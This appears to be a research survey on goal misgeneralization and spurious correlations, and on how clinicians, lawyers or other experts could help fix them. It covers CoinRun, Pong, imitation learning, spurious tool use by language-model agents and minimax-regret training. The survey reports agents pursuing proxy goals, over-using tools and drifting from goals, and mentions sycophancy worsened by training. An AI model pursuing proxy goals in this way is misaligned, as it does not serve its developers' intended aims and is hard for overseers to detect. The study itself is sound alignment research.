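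*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds another refinement by giving the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait. The other examples receive neutral or unrelated prompts, or ones that tell the model not to show the trait. This takes more work from the expert because someone has to sort the examples first, and in medicine that could require a clinician.

Training methods that rely less on knowing the spurious feature have not provided an easy alternative. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven ways of training models to be more self-consistent, using ambiance reviews among other tests. These methods had almost no systematic effect on the spurious link and usually made sycophancy worse.

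### What each method asks of an expert

| Method | What the expert would do | What she needs to know beforehand | Who did it in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Judge dozens of features in a trained classifier | What is relevant to the task | The researchers |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Choose directions to remove during training | What is relevant, and what behaviour to avoid | The researchers |
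| Inoculation prompting | Describe the unwanted pattern in a sentence | The spurious feature itself | The researchers |

Inoculation takes the least time. A clinician could write "Patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying of pneumonia" in a minute, and a developer could add it to the training prompts when fine-tuning a model on hospital records. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would not help with patterns the clinician doesn't suspect, such as the lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain. Reviewing features could reveal such a pattern, which she could then describe in a prompt.

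Some researchers have tried to save time by replacing the human judge with a language model. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how closely features were related to gender and profession. They compared its ratings with their own labels for 60 examples and adjusted the model's instructions where the two disagreed. Even then, agreement (kappa) was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and the model often missed connections that the researchers saw. Newer models may do better, but a specialist's concepts could be harder to judge than everyday ones like these.

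### Could clinicians and lawyers judge the features?

In the original SHIFT study, Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The important features in the biography task scored 81.5 on average, compared with 36.0 for the important neurons. The raters, described in the paper as crowdworkers, came from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. Even these raters often described a feature by topic, such as politics, when it responded to grammar, such as plural nouns. A lawyer or doctor might make the same mistake more often.

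Medical studies have found readable features but have not shown whether clinicians could judge them. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained sparse autoencoders on the numbers that a search system uses to match medical questions with passages. For a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the active features included "kidney stones", "quality of life" and the less helpful "pandemic impact". The researchers scored each feature's description by whether it could be used to predict which texts would activate that feature. The study had no human subjects, so no clinicians tested the descriptions.

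In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), one copy of a language model described the features and another checked the descriptions. *MedSAE* (2025) also used a model to name features from medical images, and notes that validation by medical experts is still necessary.

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) looked for features that match 26 factors legal experts use to compare trade-secret cases. In each of three language models, every factor had a single feature that separated passages with the factor from passages without it, with an AUC of at least 0.86. But a classifier using only words and word pairs separated the passages almost perfectly, so the features may respond to familiar wording instead of the legal idea. A human check confirmed the labels of 217 of 220 passages but did not cover the feature descriptions.

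The experts deliberately distinguished between a secret that someone *could* learn by taking the product apart and one that the defendant actually learned that way. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single indicator of both factors. A lawyer might accept a label such as "reverse engineering" for this feature and miss that it may not separate the two. The AUC barely reflects this problem, because most of the comparison passages are about other things. To notice it, a lawyer would need to see passages that differ only in whether the defendant actually learned the secret this way.

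An expert may also have to review many features again if a developer retrains the autoencoder. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) checked whether autoencoders learn the same features when trained on different amounts of data, in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. For one language model, the share of features with a strict one-to-one match rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million.

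An expert who judged only whether a feature is relevant would also miss an error like the one with asthma, where the feature is relevant but moves the prediction the wrong way. The expert would need to see the direction of the effect, as with an arrow in an extracted graph.

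## Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent can learn a proxy goal even if its reward in training was correct, as the mouse did when it ran to the corner instead of the cheese. Experts could try to prevent this by restricting what the agent sees, showing it what they would do, or helping to choose the situations it trains in.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts on the far left of a level and has to reach a coin on the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

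An agent like this can seem to aim for the coin because the coin often lies in its path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was aiming for the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall passable, and the agent kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic, another part of the training algorithm, estimates how much reward to expect. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with reaching the wall, although only the coin had ever earned a reward.

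In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, though it needed only half of them.

An agent can learn to follow an expert as a proxy for the intended goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a bot that knew the order. When they swapped in a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own rewards.

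### Which goal an agent learns

It is hard to predict which of several possible goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow objects or lines, and the training levels were consistent with both goals.

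Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that an object's shape usually affected agents' choices more than its colour did. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, 12 with a single goal object and 96 with one goal object and then another. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, set separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of new pairs.

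The agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the second no longer rewarded them. If the two goal objects shared a feature, such as being crosses, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result significantly. These were small agents in simple mazes, but developers also train language models in several stages. An expert who reviewed only the last stage could miss where a goal came from.

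### Language-model agents

Shah and colleagues gave an early example with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Its prompt contained ten dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables in an expression and then evaluated it. When a user entered 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" The rule "ask at least one question before answering" fitted the ten dialogues as well as the intended rule did.

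Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied a newer kind of agent, which can search the web or run Python code while answering a question. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 maths questions, where code helps. In each training run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. They then tested the model on maths questions with and without the cue. The table shows how much the cue raised the rate of web searches.

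| Cue | School maths problems | Harder maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Label that looks like a web-index entry | +39.2 points (0.9% to 40.1%) | +19.9 points (2.7% to 22.6%) |
| Tag with the word "reference" | +20.1 points (1.2% to 21.3%) | +7.7 points (1.8% to 9.5%) |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | +9.5 points (0.0% to 9.5%) | +21.7 points (1.7% to 23.4%) |

When the training questions had no cue, the same labels and instructions raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

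Checking only the final answers could miss this, because accuracy on the school problems was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. But the instruction about tags lowered accuracy on the same problems from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Programming cues in the maths questions did not have a similar effect on the use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got much better at the maths. Its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues in the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The researchers suggest that agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. This is tentative, because they tested one model, with one training run per condition.

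They removed the shortcut by changing the reward:

reward = 1 for a correct answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls.

A correct answer earned 0.5 if the agent made one unnecessary search and nothing if it made two. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each search was necessary, using a rule the researchers wrote. With this reward, the cues changed the search rate by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall. The rule did not mention the cues, so writing it did not require knowing about them. A physician could write a similar rule about when a medical agent needs to order a test.

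The shortcut also depended on how reliable the cue was. On the harder problems, the instruction about tags raised the search rate by 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue called for search, but had no effect when 70% did.

In this experiment, a misleading cue affected one step of a task, which is less serious than an agent pursuing the wrong goal throughout. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a different problem called *goal drift*, in which an agent keeps pursuing a temporary subgoal instead of returning to its main goal. For example, one agent made three more searches about the same film instead of moving on to the next step. Goal drift can happen within a single task, whether or not training taught the agent a proxy goal.

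It may be difficult to tell from a language-model agent's behaviour which goal it has learned. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models. Developers can also score each step of an agent's reasoning, but according to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this method comes mainly from maths and does not show that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

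### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a version of the concept bottleneck to build agents whose decisions people can read. Each agent receives a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations between them, and then uses a decision tree to choose an action. In the video game Pong, where two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, one of these relations is the vertical distance between the paddles.

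The tree for Pong showed that the agent moved according to the distance between its paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

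The researchers tested this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both their agents and ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. Attribution maps for the ordinary networks had not revealed this weakness, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person might expect of an agent that plays properly.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In ordinary Pong, it scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for agents that received every input, so the correction did not lower its score. The agent did not need to see the opponent because it could win with steep shots that were hard to return.

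Delfosse and colleagues, rather than an outside expert, read the decision tree and chose what to remove. Software read the object positions from the game's memory, so the agent did not have to find the objects in the image. The researchers note that mazes and platform games would need further concepts, such as the layout of the level.

Pong also fits the definition of goal misgeneralization less well than CoinRun does. The CoinRun agent kept its skills and ran to the wrong place, but the Pong agent could no longer return the ball. Hiding the opponent removed the information its skill depended on, so this test could not show whether the agent would have competently pursued another goal.

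### Why removing an input does not set a goal

Hiding the opponent from the agent worked in Pong because the agent could play without seeing it. The ball was then the best remaining signal, and the agent learned to follow it without any change to the reward.

A CoinRun agent has to see the walls, platforms and monsters to survive, so an expert can't hide them all. The expert could hide only the end wall, but the agent ran right even after passing through that wall. Its habit of moving right does not depend on any one object that the expert could remove.

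Adding an input would not be enough either. Suppose a designer gave the agent an arrow pointing to the coin. In every training level, the arrow would point roughly to the right, so an agent that followed it would earn the same reward as one that ignored it and ran right. Training would therefore not favor the agent that followed the arrow.

Delfosse and colleagues describe another kind of failure in the game Kangaroo. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed the level.

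| Game | What the agent learned | Was the reward right? | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Line up with the opponent's paddle | Yes | Remove the opponent from the inputs |
| Kangaroo | Punch monkeys | No | Reward progress towards the joey |
| CoinRun | Run right | Yes | Train on some levels with the coin elsewhere |

Restricting an agent's inputs rules out behaviour that depends on the missing information, but it does not specify the agent's goal. All other behaviour remains possible, including pursuing any proxy goal that requires only the remaining inputs.

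Tests of input restrictions often use tasks where the misleading feature is easy to separate from the rest. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) present CausalPPO, an algorithm in which the agent ignores spurious features by design. It removed at least 99.8% of the performance gap in tests where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The researchers had added the spurious features themselves, and the agent did not need them to balance the pole.

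Removing a concept from the agent's internal activity, as in concept ablation fine-tuning, has the same limitation. Blocking "the right-hand end" would help only if the agent had a representation of the coin to use instead, and some evidence suggests that the CoinRun agent did not.

### Asking people which features matter

Developers often learn an agent's reward function from people's comparisons of its behaviour, and that function can be as ambiguous as a chatbot's reward model. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned reward relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

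Asking people directly which features affect their preferences could help. Suppose that a robot carries cups of coffee, and that its careful runs are always its slow ones. The learned reward is

reward = a × care + b × slowness.

If care and slowness always change by the same amount, the comparisons determine only the sum of their weights, a + b, however many comparisons there are. If a person says that she doesn't mind how fast the robot moves, then b is zero and only care can explain her choices.

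Knowing which features people care about can help correct a reward, but an agent can still learn a proxy for the corrected reward. Correcting the reward would not have helped in CoinRun, where the reward already depended on the coin alone.

### Asking what an expert would do

In *imitation learning*, an agent learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, even though braking causes the light to come on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off.

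Masking the dashboard would fix this, as removing the opponent did in Pong. But the same input often contains both useful and misleading information. In a driving simulator study that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. When it drove by itself, it had about twice as many collisions as the other network (6.49 compared with 3.38).

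Their method finds out which features matter by asking the expert what she would do in a few well-chosen situations:

1. **Train a policy for every possible set of causes.** With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, or about a million for 20 features. The researchers therefore train a single network that can act as any of these policies, by hiding a random set of features at each step.
2. **Find situations where the policies disagree.** One example is a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. The policy that uses only the light keeps going, and the one that uses only the pedestrian brakes.
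3. **Ask the expert what she would do.** If she says "brake", this counts against the policy that uses the light.
4. **Keep the set of causes that best predicts her answers.**

The expert doesn't have to draw a graph or explain her reasons, which helps when much of her skill is hard to put into words. De Haan and colleagues report that their method needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert for the right action as the agent practises. But their demonstrations were computer-generated, so the experiments do not show how well human drivers would answer. If no expert is available, their method can instead test the policies and compare their rewards.

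*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the tests used simplified environments and the researchers had added the misleading feature themselves. Later work has tried to reduce the burden on experts. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look while they perform the task. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) identifies the features to hide by varying the starting situation, without questioning an expert or using a causal graph. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes the problem as unsolved. Each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and the general remedy of questioning an expert during training is expensive.

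Questions about actions can also reveal a proxy goal, but only in situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions. "Run right" and "go to the coin" lead to much the same actions in every CoinRun training level, so a search for disagreements would find no useful questions unless someone first thought of moving the coin.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent could also ask for help when something unfamiliar happens. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). The "expert" was another agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, which supplied the next action whenever the first agent asked. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 levels.

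Asking for help when the agent was unsure which action to take worked better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random times did significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to help. Methods that detected unusual images did only about as well as asking at random.

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other was given only the first agent's internal activity. It asked mostly near ledges, 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin at all. The agent could succeed during training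 without detecting the coin, so nothing in training would have led it to treat a misplaced coin as unusual.

A human expert on call would face the same difficulty. Even if she knows exactly where the agent should go, an agent that does not detect what has changed will not ask her at the right moment.

### Training for the worst case

The simplest remedy is to include situations in training where the proxy goal fails. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a game that Shah and colleagues studied, an agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone. Training on longer episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed this.

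In both cases the researchers knew which situations to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a way to find them without anyone naming the proxy goal. It uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a situation and the return that the agent gets. (The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.)

Ordinary training aims for a high average return over a fixed mix of situations. Take the mouse again, and suppose that returns run from 0 to 1. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 maze in 10,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner can do perfectly in all the others. Even if it gets nothing in the exceptions, its average return is only

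1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001

below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within 1/1,000 of the best, this mouse passes easily. Now suppose that in use, the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes, and that the mouse loses 0.8 in each of them. Its average return is then 0.72 below the best.

The first theorem generalises this example. If the share of revealing situations in training is no larger than the margin at which training may stop, some policy that pursues the proxy will do well enough for training to stop. The average return therefore cannot rule out such a policy, though the theorem does not show that training will find it.

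*Minimax regret* replaces the average with the worst case. An adversary chooses the situations where the agent's regret is highest, and training minimizes that regret. The adversary would give the mouse that goes to the corner only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret in those mazes is 0.8, 800 times the allowed margin, so it fails.

According to the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within the margin of the smallest possible also comes within that margin of the best return on every mix of the available situations. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. A perfect agent could then get the best possible return in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy that meets the theorem's condition therefore has a regret of at most 0.001 in every maze the adversary could choose.

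Using regret instead of low return matters when some mazes have no solution. An adversary looking for low returns could keep choosing those mazes, where the agent can learn nothing. The agent's regret on them is zero because no agent could do better.

### Did it work in practice?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated maze games, varying the share of revealing levels from 0% to 10%. The last column shows roughly what share ordinary training needed to avoid learning the proxy.

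| Game | Proxy goal | Levels that reveal it | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | More keys than chests | 10% |

The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible performance, and train on those more often. A simple version reuses only levels that have already turned up, while a more flexible one also makes small changes to them. In the first game, agents trained with any of these methods avoided the proxy when 1% of levels were revealing, and some methods achieved this with fewer.

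The results depended on how well the methods estimated regret. Normally, nobody knows the best possible return in a level, so the methods used the highest return the agent had achieved there. When the researchers instead calculated the true best return for each maze, the flexible method worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000.

However, the flexible method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests when it used the estimated return. An agent that collects too many keys rarely gets a high return in the revealing levels, so its best result there is a poor estimate of the highest possible return. The method therefore underestimated the agent's regret and chose the wrong levels.

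The methods also failed when training included no revealing levels, unless changes to existing levels could create some. The second theorem covers only situations that the adversary can choose, so if the cheese never moves in any level available to the adversary, the theorem doesn't cover levels where it does.

### Where experts could help

Developers can use minimax regret without knowing the proxy goal, but they must be able to generate situations that reveal it and reward the agent correctly in them. The researchers could do both in these experiments because they wrote the games and the rewards. Outside a game, domain experts might have to help identify those situations and the correct rewards.

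Domain experts could identify which features of an environment can vary independently. An expert who knows that coins can appear anywhere in a level would let the simulator move them, even if she had never heard of an agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. This is like leaving an arrow out of a causal graph, because both mean that the coin's position does not depend on where the level ends.

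Experts could also use their knowledge of which features matter to them to decide what should count as success in unusual cases, where an ordinary reward may be wrong. And they could estimate the best achievable result, which might have prevented the failure with keys and chests. For example, a physician may know that a group of patients could do much better, even if no policy has achieved this in the simulator.

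An error in the simulator could make the method fail. Suppose developers use a simulator built from a hospital's records to train an agent to decide which pneumonia patients to admit. If the simulator gives asthmatic patients the same low risk at home as they had in intensive care, sending them home will produce no measured regret. The adversary would then not select those patients, however long it searched, until a clinician corrected the simulator.
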